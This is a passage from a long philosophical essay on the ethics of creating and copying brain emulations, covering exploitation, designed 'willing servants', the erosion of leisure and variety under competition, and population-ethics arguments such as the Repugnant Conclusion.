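Another reply is that creators owe the people they make more than a life with slightly more good than bad in it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift and it hits you on the head. The gold may more than make up for the injury, but she thinks you have still been harmed. Creating a person might similarly harm them by imposing pain or hardship, even if the good in their life outweighs it.

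This gives the investor a reason to remove hardships where he can, but it seems too weak to show that he was wrong to make the lawyer. Every human life contains pain, so by itself the argument also counts against having any child.

Other philosophers set a minimum. Bonnie Steinbock thinks a life should hold a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. The lawyer probably passes, since she enjoys her work and gets on with her colleagues. Eduardo Rivera-López uses a normal threshold of quality of life. An em with hardly any leisure might fall below what is normal for humans today but not below what is normal for ems, and it is not obvious which standard should count. Doran Smolkin asks whether creating someone causes them to exist without some of the central goods needed to flourish, one of which is autonomy. He would find fault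 with a life in a virtual palace that the person could not leave.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest more specific duties. Creators should consider the welfare of the minds they make, and should design and treat them so that they are likely to approve of having been created. They should also try to avoid making a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve, which covers Stuart Armstrong's ems, who want to live but do not enjoy it. These duties apply to whoever starts a particular copy as well as to whoever developed the original mind, so an investor could not pass all responsibility to the company that did the scan.

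A creator would have duties before any contented worker existed. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) imagine a company building an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She goes through the equivalent of several million years of disordered processing before her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or psychotic. Once she can think clearly, the company tests her by deceiving her into believing she has escaped. When it dislikes the result, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. Scanning one healthy person instead might avoid some of this. But if the first working emulation came after a long series of failed ones who suffered, its good life would not show that its makers had treated the others acceptably.

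### Exploitation that benefits both sides

Suppose a motorist's car breaks down in a snowstorm, and a passing tow-truck driver demands $5,000 for a tow that normally costs $200. She pays, and both of them are better off than if he had driven past. Most people would still say that he exploited her. A person can take unfair advantage of someone's weak position and still leave them better off.

The debate about sweatshops is largely about whether an employer can wrong workers by hiring them, even if the job benefits them. Defenders point out that workers often choose a sweatshop because their other options are worse, so closing it may hurt them. They also ask how hiring someone on bad terms can be worse than not hiring them at all, which people don't usually condemn. Critics answer that a person who chooses to deal with someone takes on a duty to deal fairly, even if he had no duty to deal with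 them.

The philosopher Hallie Liberto applies the idea of exploitation to Kavka's case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents her view, the wrong is treating the future person unfairly compared with people who already exist. The enslaved couple are not to blame because they are not exploiting their child. If the exploitation is itself wrongful, Parfit's point about waived rights no longer settles the matter.

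How well this charge fits an investor depends on how much he gains. When the first em could earn 100, a lender with no rivals might have kept 98 and left her only the 2 she needed to run. That lender looks much like the tow-truck driver, though competition would have forced lenders to leave her more. Once the wage has fallen to 2, an investor earns only the ordinary return on his money, so he has no large gain to share. He would still exploit ems in Liberto's sense if he denied them protections that human lawyers have, such as limits on hours.

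The owners of land, buildings and machines do gain a great deal as wages fall. If a government in the illustrative economy taxed them and paid every em 0.4 without also limiting copying, investors would fund new copies until the wage fell to 1.6, and about 3,900 ems would again be living on 2 each. Bostrom and Shulman argue that a universal safety net for digital minds would require regulating their reproduction in the short run. So if the workers are exploited, the fault may lie more with the rules of the economy than with any one lender.

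The comparison with sweatshops fails in one important respect. A sweatshop worker needs an income whether or not the factory opens, so an employer who refuses to hire her leaves her poor. The copied lawyer needs the investor's loan only if he makes her, so declining to make her leaves nobody poor, and he cannot claim to be relieving a need that already existed. His best defence is that he gave her a good life, and that defence is weaker if he kept most of what her work earned.

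### Making people who want to serve

So far the lawyer has been an ordinary person who happens to like her work. According to a discussion on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that artificial minds could be persons in the full moral sense and that we could still design them as our dedicated servants. He compares them with employees such as a man who reasonably decides that he doesn't mind washing dishes all day and wants little that his wages won't buy. Petersen thinks an artificial person could be designed to come to the same conclusion, and that this could be just as reasonable.

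Bartek Chomanski concedes that building such servants might do society more good than harm, and that they might even count as autonomous on some accounts. He objects that their makers show the vice of manipulativeness by arranging in advance what the servants will want. A later article, *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, argues that this charge applies to many more kinds of artificial person than servants, though it describes ways to design some that would avoid it. This seems awkward for Chomanski, because an engineer who gave a new mind a love of music would also be choosing its desires. Bostrom and Shulman hold that designing a mind's motives is not generally wrong, though particular ways of doing it may be. Chomanski himself does not want building such servants to be a crime, and argues in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial…* that its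 wrongness is not sufficient reason to make it one.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to the servant's attitude toward itself, arguing that an artificial mind with human-grade moral status should have an appropriate appreciation of its own value. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, illustrates this with a talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself when they order steak. Nobody frustrates the cow's wishes, but he still thinks something is badly wrong because the cow does not see that its life is worth more than somebody's dinner. He accepts that classical utilitarians will probably disagree, since a world full of delighted servants contains a lot of pleasure and very little suffering.

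Bales objects that willing servants lack autonomy, by which he means appropriate self-government. He defines a willing servant as one created to satisfy our desires or follow our orders, who wants to do so and has no contrary desires. He focuses on servants who have no desires unrelated to serving, and stipulates that they are happy and could leave. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and to cook because a human wants to eat, so everything it wants depends on what a human wants. Bales thinks it also matters how the servant came to have those desires. He borrows an example from Alfred Mele in which Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is not, until the dean hypnotises Beth into having a mind much like Ann's. Although Beth now wants the same things as Ann, only Ann seems to govern herself.

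Petersen has also pointed to labradors, which people bred to enjoy retrieving. Bales replies that a labrador has many desires that do not depend on ours, and often wants to keep fetching long after its owner wants to stop. He also thinks respecting a dog's agency probably requires less than respecting a person's. He concludes that we have strong reasons not to create willing servants, though other reasons could outweigh them.

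### Choosing willing people instead of designing them

Employers in Hanson's forecast would mostly find and copy people who already have the attitudes they want. Using this approach, the dean in Mele's example would leave Beth alone and make a thousand copies of Ann. Each copy would have the desires Ann developed over her own life, and nobody would have overridden anyone's mind.

This answers much of the case against willing servants. Bales explicitly contrasts them with people who serve to earn a wage, and the lawyer has friends, tastes and a pride in good drafting that nobody prescribed. Schwitzgebel and Garza argued that Petersen's dishwasher may choose his job freely only because he had, or should have had, a long childhood to explore his values and reject those his parents preferred. An artificial person would need something similar. A copied em remembers such a childhood, and it shaped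 what she wants.

The worker may also respect herself. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, a sixty-year-old man who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at the University of California, Riverside, since graduating from the university in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the job and has never sought a grander one. If a copy of Cam felt the same way, it would be odd to say that its maker had created a servile person.

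Selection does not remove every worry, however. Bales objects partly because a willing servant exists in order to serve, which is also true of an em whom an investor funds only for her work. The investor could have searched billions of people for what Hanson called "extreme and pliable values". The resulting population of copies could be as compliant as any that an engineer might design, even though no single copy would have a servile history. Even genuine consent might give each em little protection if employers could replace anyone who asked for more.

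Repeated selection also gradually becomes design. Suppose a firm makes a thousand copies of the lawyer, tweaks each slightly differently, keeps the one who objects least to long hours, and repeats this fifty times. The firm's preferences will have shaped the final copy more than the lawyer's childhood did. The firm has done by trial and error roughly what the dean did by hypnosis, so Bales's objection applies almost in full.

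### Poor parents and investors

People who expect to be poor all their lives have children who will probably be poor too, and few call this wrong. If it were wrong to create someone who would live near subsistence, nearly every parent before the past few centuries would have acted wrongly. Hanson compares an em who accepts many poorer copies in place of one rich one to parents who accept the expense of children when they could have had a life of leisure.

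Bales considers parents in a very repressive society, whose child will have almost no autonomy. He thinks this differs from creating a mere servant, because the parents need not intend the child to be servile and any real child would still have far more autonomy than a mere servant. He also thinks people have a broad right to have children because raising them gives meaning to many lives, and he doubts that anyone has such a right to create artificial minds. An em who wanted a copy for companionship might have some claim to a similar right, but a company seeking a return on its capital would not.

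Low pay does not distinguish the investor from poor parents, since their children may be just as poor. The difference might instead be his profit motive. Epoché Magazine (2024) published an argument that creating an artificial person as a mere means exploits that person and is therefore wrong. But farming families have often had children partly to help with the harvest, and we do not usually condemn them if they also loved the children and treated them well. Some philosophers hold that whether a parent wrongs a child depends on whether the parent showed enough concern for how the child's life would go. Strangely, this implies that two investors could offer identical terms to identical copies and only the colder one would do wrong. Motive may matter mainly because it affects treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that profit-oriented firms may lack normal parental sympathies, and they want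 regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

Control seems to be a bigger difference. Poor parents usually cannot make their child rich, and they spend what they have on the child. An investor chooses the size of the debt, the hours and what happens if the copy wants to stop, and he takes money from her. We would judge parents harshly if they could easily have given their daughter a comfortable life but kept her poor so that she would work for them. When the wage is 2, an investor cannot raise the lawyer's pay without making a loss, but he can still make sure that she can leave and that her debt will end. If he does both, and has not tampered with what she wants, it is hard to see how he has wronged her.

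Creating many new copies can also harm existing ems, and the non-identity problem does not answer that complaint. In an example from David Heyd, cited in the encyclopedia, someone buries glass in a wood before conceiving a child. This may not make their own child worse off, if that child would not otherwise have existed, but it can injure a neighbour's child. Similarly, in the illustrative economy, investors make the first hundred workers worse off by funding another 2,400, which cuts the first hundred's pay from 10 to 2.

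People do not usually think that a baker wrongs his rivals by opening a shop and forcing prices down, but those rivals can often move to another trade. The first hundred ems may find copies of somebody equally good in every trade they try. One more copy, like one more child in a poor family, has almost no effect on wages. An investor who held back out of concern for the first hundred would therefore barely change what they earned, and only a rule that bound all investors could protect them.

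## Revulsion, changed values and the loss of human ways of life

Someone could accept that the contented lawyer has a good life and that nobody wronged her by copying her, but still hate the idea of humanity turning into a trillion people like her. They would object that the world would have less leisure, fewer children, fewer kinds of people, and less thought about anything except work.

A loss like this can seem real even if no one is worse off. When the last speakers of a language happily switch to another to get better jobs, each of them may be better off, yet many people would feel that something valuable had been lost. People who think an outcome can be worse only if someone's life goes worse will disagree.

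Hanson expects most working ems to be near the age at which people do their best work, so few would be living through childhood, though nearly all would remember one. Ems would also be less varied than people are today, because employers would copy so few people. In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander imagines Elon Musk going to a bar with a friend who is also Elon Musk, where a third Elon Musk already knows what they drink. All three might enjoy the evening, but a million such evenings would be much less varied than a million evenings in today's bars.

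Leisure and childhood need not disappear altogether. Alexander imagines biological humans living comfortably on their investments in enclaves like those of the Amish. If they did, both might continue on roughly today's scale, and the ems would be an addition to human life. The objection is much stronger if the em economy eventually displaces those humans.

People outside these debates can find the em world just as repellent. Steven Poole, in lines from his Guardian review that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, calls it a "hellish cyberworld" and wonders why Hanson, who has arranged to be frozen when he dies, would want to wake up in it. Poole says he would treat an offer to upload his mind and destroy his body as a threat of murder, and suspects that ems would feel much the same about being deleted. Hanson answered that not everyone need share Poole's feelings, and that a few willing volunteers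 would be enough to fill the em world. This defends the forecast well but does not show that Poole is wrong to be horrified. Hanson added that he does not find the em world appalling, and would be quite disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind.

### Alexander's fear and Hanson's reply

Alexander points out that the em world has little crime, plenty of food and full employment, but so does the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug. He thinks the point of such fiction is that people value things besides material security.

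He is more worried about what employers would do to em minds. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and some antidepressants dull sexual desire. Ems have no bodies to damage and can restart from a backup, so employers could give them far stronger versions of these drugs. If the lawyer began to wonder about philosophy while drafting a contract, her employer could raise the dose. An employer who also controlled her reward centre could remove her desire to think about anything except the contract.

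Alexander then describes a more extreme future, inspired by the philosopher Nick Land, which he calls the Ascended Economy. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The company replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, and each change raises profits. Eventually an investment fund run by algorithms owns it, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company did this, the economy could keep growing, and even reach other planets, with nobody left to enjoy it.

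He sees almost no interesting difference between that economy and one staffed by fully altered ems. But near the end of the review he concedes that the Ascended Economy might be morally neutral, because its machinery would be either unconscious or permanently blissful.

Many readers questioned the idea, and Alexander admitted in *Ascended Economy?* that he "probably went too far". He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to humans and later ones sold to those companies, so all production should trace back to something a human wants. The exception would be a loop that formed by accident. For example, a steel company and a mining-robot company could keep expanding by trading with each other, even if nobody else wanted either product. Alexander does not expect this future, because he thinks superintelligent AI would transform the world before such an economy could develop.

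The em economy seems importantly different because ems would be consumers as well as workers, and would buy hardware because they wanted to go on living. Alexander says that heavily altered ems would not be doing anything interesting with their consciousness, but a surgeon absorbed in a five-hour operation is conscious throughout and may enjoy it very much. His argument shows that em lives could become very narrow, but not that ems would lack the consciousness to enjoy them.

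In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander values leisure so highly that he cannot see people who focus on work as human, conscious or morally valuable. He found this ironic, since Alexander had a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays on many subjects. Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is". Hanson's reply answers an objection to hard work alone, but Alexander's bleakest remarks were about ems with drugged minds.

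Hanson argues more convincingly that much of what Alexander fears losing helps people work. Breaks raise output even when workers are well motivated. People whose minds wander can notice problems or opportunities they would miss if they stayed focused. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help form. These traits helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects ems to adapt them to new uses.

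This is a reason to doubt that thoughtless workers would dominate early on, but Hanson claims no more than that and offers no assurances about the long term. In a passage of his book that Alexander quotes, he also writes that tweaks might greatly reduce ems' desire for sex and intimate relationships without making them less productive, and that many of the most productive ems might accept them. So love could be lost even on Hanson's account. His argument also applies only to what pays for itself, which may include a lawyer's ten-minute break but not her two-week holiday.

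One of Hanson's readers asked why a company would not prefer an altered em that did the same work with 10% less processing power, even if its designers took 5% of its wages as a licence fee. In the illustrative economy, an ordinary em costs 2 to run, so the altered one would cost 1.8. Copying would push the wage down to about 1.89, which would cover the altered em's hardware and fee but not an ordinary em's running costs. If the saving came from removing daydreams, ems who daydreamed would lose their jobs, even though nobody had objected to daydreaming.

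### Bostrom's account of what competition removes

Bostrom's 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution" considers what would happen if such competition lasted a long time. People put effort into jokes, music, dancing, games and friendship, and he suggests that some of these habits may have spread because they were hard-to-fake signs of a healthy body and a good brain. If future minds could prove their quality with less effort, for instance by letting an auditor inspect them, the displays might only waste resources, and minds that kept them up would then lose ground to minds that did not.

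The effect can be large even if the cost is small. Suppose two groups of ems start equal in number. One invests everything it earns and grows by 10% in each round of copying, while the other spends a little on music and grows by 9%. After 100 rounds, the first group is about two and a half times as large as the second, and after 500 rounds it is about 96 times as large. Both groups are still growing, so music has declined only as a share of what people do. It starts to disappear when hardware or energy runs short and the musicians can no longer outbid their rivals.

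*Technology will destroy human nature* (Sotala 2012) quotes another of Bostrom's scenarios as an example of how technology might remove limits that now protect people. We can't hand over all our thinking to outside programs, but an em might one day rent modules for arithmetic, then for language and for decisions about its own life. If the modules were not conscious, and minds that relied on them worked better, the economy could end up full of intelligent activity that nobody experienced.

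Sotala also mentions Spiegelman's monsters, though as a comparison for AI systems that outcompete those built to protect humanity. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put a virus's genetic material in test tubes with everything it needed to be copied, and repeatedly moved some copies to fresh tubes. Shorter strands copied faster. After 74 transfers, the strands had lost 83% of their length, including genes that the virus needed to infect bacteria but that did not help the strands get copied in the tubes.

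Some of these losses would require much more change to a human brain than others. Employers could reduce leisure and variety with unaltered ems by copying people who like to work. Selection could favour people who care little for music or jokes, but it could not produce an em with less interest in them than the least interested person on Earth. Dulling sexual desire or preventing daydreams would take modest tweaks of the kind Hanson allows for. Replacing whole parts of a mind would take much more, because engineers would have to understand how those parts work together. The case for ems rests on being able to run a brain without that understanding.

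If an accurate em is conscious, its copies would be too, however many were made. The loss of consciousness would therefore probably come after the period Hanson describes, when heavily altered minds or other AI systems replaced ems. That makes it a weak reason to think early ems would not be conscious, but it might still be a reason to fear where the em economy would lead.

### Foragers, farmers and disowned children

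Hanson's general answer to people who would reject their em descendants, reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, is to compare them to parents who disown a child. His examples are a child who refuses to fight for his country and one who works for a cigarette company. He accepts that a child can betray a parent's deepest values, but he thinks the parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking really is one of those values, or just an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. He thinks they would be wise to study the child's life before deciding.

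Hanson thinks we should treat our descendants with care. Foragers often despised the way of life of neighboring farmers, and farmers often despised industrial society. Many must have wanted to disown descendants who took up the new ways. He expects emulations to differ from us as much as we differ from farmers, so we should expect to dislike much of what they do, whether or not it is bad.

Alexander agrees that his ancestors would have been horrified by the present. History shows that people recoil from changes their descendants are glad of, but not that they were always wrong to do so. Skeletons suggest that early farmers in several regions were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them, so a forager who thought farming a miserable way to live may have been right.

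Caplan disputes how different the eras were. On Econlib, he says he sees "a largely constant human nature" in old books and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as credible as modern ones. If he is right, we might understand the lives of unaltered ems more easily than Hanson suggests. But the move from foraging to farming would then be a poor guide to the effects of tweaking ems, because it left human nature much as it was and the tweaks might not.

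The comparison with children also depends on the ems resembling us. In the exchange posted as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, someone replied to Hanson that calling a computer virus our descendant would not settle how we should regard it. The word fits an unaltered em much better, since the em remembers a human family and childhood, but it fits less well as engineers replace more of the em's mind. In the same exchange, Hanson said that people are rightly wary of the global control needed to stop anyone creating descendants without approved values, though he accepted that it should be among the options.

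His advice to listen to the ems themselves may correct our mistakes about their lives, such as assuming they are lonely when they are not. But employers would have selected ems who approve of their way of life, so their approval, like their wish to live, would be weak evidence that it was good. Hanson's later work on what he calls cultural drift does not address this problem. In The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says that selection makes the most adaptive cultures grow, and worries that it may be too weak to do so. In Bostrom's scenario, selection works extremely well and removes nearly everything people care about.

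Hanson accepts that people who study the em world closely and still want to disown it may be true to their deepest values, and he does not claim to have refuted them.

### How much revulsion counts as evidence

Many white Americans once felt disgust at the idea of sharing a swimming pool with black Americans. Their disgust came from prejudice and false beliefs. It was not evidence that sharing the pool was wrong, and it would have been a terrible guide to policy.

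Revulsion can also be right. Alexander recalls a science fiction story set in an otherwise fairly ordinary future of starships and alien worlds, where rape is legal and people regard opposition to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. They may have been unfair to him, but they were right that such a society would be doing something terrible, even if its members approved. The idea has some basis in real law, since English courts did not treat rape within marriage as a crime until 1991.

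Alexander uses the story against people who approve in advance of whatever their descendants will value. He thinks they are comfortable doing this because they picture only values slightly more progressive than their own, and that they get angry when someone describes a future whose values offend them.

Revulsion is therefore some evidence that a change is bad, but it is weaker evidence the more often people also recoil from harmless changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all large social changes are bad and the rest are harmless, and that people recoil from 90% of the bad ones and 60% of the harmless ones. A change that people recoil from then has a 60% chance of being bad, up from 50%. If they recoiled from only 10% of harmless changes, the chance would be 90%. Hanson's history suggests that people often recoil from harmless changes, which would make 60% the more realistic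 figure.

Whether the feeling fades as people learn more is a better guide. Someone disgusted by a shared pool can look for harm and find none, but the case against legal rape gets stronger as people learn what it does to the victim. Part of the horror at the em world would probably fade on closer inspection, because it comes from imagining ourselves there, a mistake that *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014) warns against. The lawyer, for example, has friends at work and no family waiting for her at home.

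The horror at Alexander's drugged workers seems more likely to last, because a closer look would reveal more of what their employers had taken from them, including the capacity to wonder whether they wanted anything else. People who feel only a vague dread of copies and virtual offices should probably give it little weight until they can say what they think would be lost.

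## The argument from the number of worthwhile lives

Someone can accept that an em world would lose much of what people now value and still want it to exist, because so many people would be alive in it. Defenders of this argument usually leave some of its steps unstated.

1. Nearly every em would have a life worth living.
2. An em economy would contain trillions of ems, almost none of whom would otherwise exist.
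3. Adding a person whose life is worth living makes the world better if nobody else loses by it, and adding many such people improves it in proportion to the welfare in their lives.
4. Humans would lose nothing when ems arrived, or would lose much less than the ems gained.
5. The world would lose nothing else of comparable importance.
6. The em world would therefore be better than a world without it.

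Nobody can yet establish the first premise, because there is so little evidence about how ems would feel. People who worry about losing childhood, leisure and variety would reject the fifth. Philosophers argue mostly about the third.

Hanson came close to making this argument in the online discussion of Armstrong's post about unhappy ems. When asked how his em future compared with life now, he objected that nobody would get to choose between the two. But he said that ems would mean "adding trillions of ems with lives worth living" to billions of humans, whose own lives would be about as good either way, and he found that prospect appealing. In the passage on disowned descendants that appears in *Superintelligence 18*, he added that the em era might also be far better at keeping civilization from dying out.

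Few people judge the future by counting good lives. In the "Choices" chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites a study in which people evaluating possible futures for 2050 cared mostly about how honest, warm and friendly future people would be, and very little about population, pleasure or wealth. He suspects that people give such answers partly to show respect for social norms. Even so, someone who cares mainly about kindness would want to know how ems treat one another before considering how many there are.

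### Hanson's ratings

In June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate three scenarios from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson's book describes it, and the age of em if it ended in human extinction within one calendar year.

Hanson protested that his personal values should not affect anyone's opinion of the book, but he answered. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible future to 10 for the best, he gave a 2 to humans carrying on without any AI until they naturally died out, and a 5 to reaching the em stage. If biological humans went extinct a year later, he would lower the 5 to 4.9. That 0.1 loss is a thirtieth of the three-point gain from reaching the em stage.

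Caplan replied the next day in a second Econlib post (2016) that he had expected and feared this answer. He was not worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that even infinitely many ems would not make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to see robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson saw no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

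Hanson gave two answers in the comments. He denied being indifferent, because a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future is huge. He also said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think that consciousness or moral value requires a body made of many atoms with exactly eight protons. (Those are oxygen atoms, which make up most of the human body by weight.)

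Hanson's first answer is arithmetically correct. If the three points between 2 and 5 stood for ten trillion good em lives, a tenth of a point would stand for about 330 billion. But Caplan thinks no number of ems could outweigh the loss, wherever Hanson puts it on the scale, which is consistent for someone who believes that ems feel nothing.

The second answer seems weaker, because someone can value ems and humans equally and still be horrified that billions of people would die. The existence of trillions of others would not compensate them. One of Caplan's readers suggested imagining that everyone wakes up tomorrow inside a computer, with their minds unchanged and robot bodies available for almost nothing. If that seems much less terrible than extinction, the horror must come mainly from the deaths.

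The ratings also do not show how much Hanson values the trillions of em lives on their own. His rating of 5 reflects a decent chance that civilization would continue beyond the em stage, so someone who cared only about the distant future might give similar scores.

### One population on four views

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten billion humans each have a lifetime welfare of 50, where 0 is the neutral level. An em economy adds ten trillion ems with a lifetime welfare of 1 each, and leaves the humans as well off as before. The last column gives the result if the ems' lives are slightly bad, at −0.1 each.

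| View | Humans only | With ems at 1 | With ems at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 500 billion | 10.5 trillion | −500 billion |
| Average | 50 | About 1.05 | About −0.05 |
| Critical level of 2 | 480 billion | −9.52 trillion | −20.52 trillion |
| Person-affecting | – | Neither better nor worse | Neither, unless bad lives count against it |

On the total view, contented ems make this world 21 times as good. The conclusion reverses if each em's welfare falls by 1.1, about 2% of the distance between a human life and the neutral level. If each em's welfare were −0.05, the ems' lives would exactly cancel the value of the humans' lives. Nobody could measure an em's welfare that precisely, let alone forecast it.

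The number of ems is also a poor guide to the amount of welfare. Shulman and Bostrom argue that what matters is how long a life feels to the person living it, so a fast em could experience far more happiness or misery in a calendar year than a slow one. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) mainly counts individuals and treats the scale of their welfare as a separate concern. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts how soon after the first digital mind the collective welfare capacity of all such minds would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion or a trillion humans. Welfare capacity is closer to the measure required by the total view, but a mind with a great capacity for welfare might be suffering.

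On a strict person-affecting view, creating ems is neither good nor bad in itself, because it makes nobody who would exist anyway better or worse off. If the em economy also made humans richer, it would be better on this view, but only because of the humans' gains.

The em world fares worst under the critical-level view. If the critical level is 2, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above 2, so each em at 1 makes the world worse by 1. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, applies this kind of view to Hanson's forecast and concludes that the em world looks like a "moral catastrophe", because temporary copies would do most of the work. A copy's single working day, however pleasant, seems too short for its welfare to exceed any critical level high enough to be useful.

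On the critical-level view, dividing a life among many copies can change its contribution from positive to negative. Suppose an em's life has a welfare of 10 and the critical level is 2. Her life adds 8 to the value of the world. If the same experiences were divided equally among a thousand temporary copies, each copy would have a welfare of 0.01, and together they would subtract 1,990. On the total view, the experiences add 10 in both cases.

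Mogensen accepts that it is hard to say where one person ends and another begins in such a world. If a copy's working day counts as a forgotten day in its original's life, as Hanson's comparison with a drunken party suggests, there is only one life with a welfare of 10, and the outcome is no longer a catastrophe on the critical-level view. So supporters of that view must decide how many people are in the em world before they can judge it.

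### The Repugnant Conclusion and mere addition

The Repugnant Conclusion follows from the total view because enough small amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed large amount. On this view, a population of ten billion people at welfare level 50 is worse than one of 501 billion at level 1. Parfit pictured the people in the larger population as never suffering, but having nothing in their lives except "muzak and potatoes". Most people find it very hard to believe that such a world could be better.

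In that comparison, only one of the two populations contains the excellent lives. Hanson's ems would be added to the human population. As long as the humans keep their wealth, the case is closer to what Parfit called mere addition, in which extra people have lives worth living, affect nobody else, and exist without any social injustice. This is much harder to object to, because someone who thinks the smaller world is better has to explain how adding people made the world worse when nobody already there lost anything and all the new people were glad to be there.

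The em world does not quite meet Parfit's conditions, though. The ems would work for human-owned companies, and many humans would live on the profits. If it is unjust for some people in an economy to live so much better than others, adding the ems also adds an injustice. Parfit also thought only that mere addition does not make the world worse, whereas the third premise requires it to make the world better.

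#### Would the humans keep their wealth?

Hanson wrote in *The Age of Em* that it was a "reasonable hope" for humans to become the retirees of the em world. Because today's workers rarely rob or kill retirees, he thought ems might treat humans similarly if both relied on the same legal and financial systems. Caplan pointed out on Bet On It that ems would live through millennia in a single human year. Assuming about a hundred em generations in that year, each with only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated a chance of around 40% that it would happen within the year.

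Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that he had never meant to offer that much reassurance. He could say little about what would happen to humans after the year or two of the em era. Humans with no savings could lose out much sooner.

Suppose two billion of the ten billion humans suffer such losses, and their welfare falls from 50 to 20. They lose 60 billion in total, but the ems' lives contain 10 trillion, so the world is still far better on the total view, though it is now worse on the person-affecting view. The defender can keep the fourth premise by relying on its second half, but can no longer claim that the ems have made nobody worse off.

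The total view could also justify replacing the humans. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. If ems and humans lived equally long, those resources would support either one human with a welfare of 50 or 120 ems with a welfare of 1 each. A strict utilitarian would keep choosing the ems until no humans were left, unless the humans were useful in some other way. This would be the Repugnant Conclusion, because the excellent lives would be gone.

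Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise for a future in which some digital minds are far better than humans at turning resources into welfare. Those minds would get 99.99% of resources and humans would get 0.01%. A utilitarian would get 99.99% of what she wanted. Humans might be more than 90% as well off as if they had kept everything, because digital minds would have made the world much richer. The proposal seems attractive on almost any view. As Shulman and Bostrom say, the harder problem is stopping the stronger side from taking the rest later.

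### Defending the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Michael Huemer defended it in his 2008 paper "In Defence of Repugnance" with an example about three worlds. In the first, a million people have a welfare of 100. In the second, the same million people are at 101, and another 99 million are at 1. In the third, all hundred million are at 3.

The second world seems better than the first, because the original million have all gained and the newcomers have lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because its total welfare is 50% larger and everyone has an equal share. If the third is better than the second and the second is better than the first, the third must be better than the first. A world of a hundred million people at 3 would then be better than a world of a million at 100, and repeating the argument with larger populations leads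 to the Repugnant Conclusion.

An em world in which humans get slightly richer is like Huemer's second world, so defending it requires only his first step. Someone could accept that step and still reject the Repugnant Conclusion by denying the second. But anyone who accepts the first step and thinks equality matters will find the second hard to reject. In the illustration, moving from humans at 50 and ems at 1 to everyone at 2 would nearly double total welfare, and only the humans would lose.

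Huemer also argued that we should not trust our reactions to populations this large. A trillion people is a thousand times as many as a billion, but few of us feel a thousand times as strongly about them. We may also ask which world we would prefer to live in rather than which is better. Some of the revulsion at the em world comes from this second mistake.

Torbjörn Tännsjö offers a different defence, that ordinary lives today may be closer to the neutral level than we like to admit. If so, a world of lives barely worth living would be much like ours. Mogensen also mentions this possibility, but he cites a survey in which 83.6% of people around the world said they were very or quite happy. He notes that people may overstate their happiness. Tännsjö's defence would make the em world less strange, but it could also undermine the first premise. If comfortable people are barely above the neutral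 level, an em with less leisure and no family could easily be below it.

In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and 28 co-authors published a joint statement called "What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?" They agreed that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the main aim of research in the field. They were not endorsing the conclusion, and their agreement doesn't settle the ethical question. But the statement does mean that a critic of the em world needs to offer a better theory as well as point out that the argument for it has a repugnant implication.

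### Ways out and what they cost

The critical-level view avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by treating some lives as bad additions to the world even though the people living them are glad to have them. In the illustration, adding ten trillion contented ems at 1 reduces the value of the world by 10 trillion, while adding 100 billion people in agony at −50 reduces it by only 5.2 trillion. On this view, someone forced to choose between the two should create the people in agony. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and many find it at least as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

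Mogensen points out a similar problem with animals. Any critical level high enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is probably above the welfare of most wild animals. The world would then be better without nearly all of them, even if their lives are worth living. Setting a lower critical level for simpler creatures would avoid this, but then enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any number of flourishing humans.

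On the average view, the em world is bad because its average welfare is so low, but that result depends on who is counted. If the average also includes 100 trillion animals at 0.5, another invented figure, it rises from about 0.505 to 0.55 when the ems arrive, so on this view they improve the world. The average view also implies that if everyone alive were in torment at −10, creating more people at −5 would make things better.

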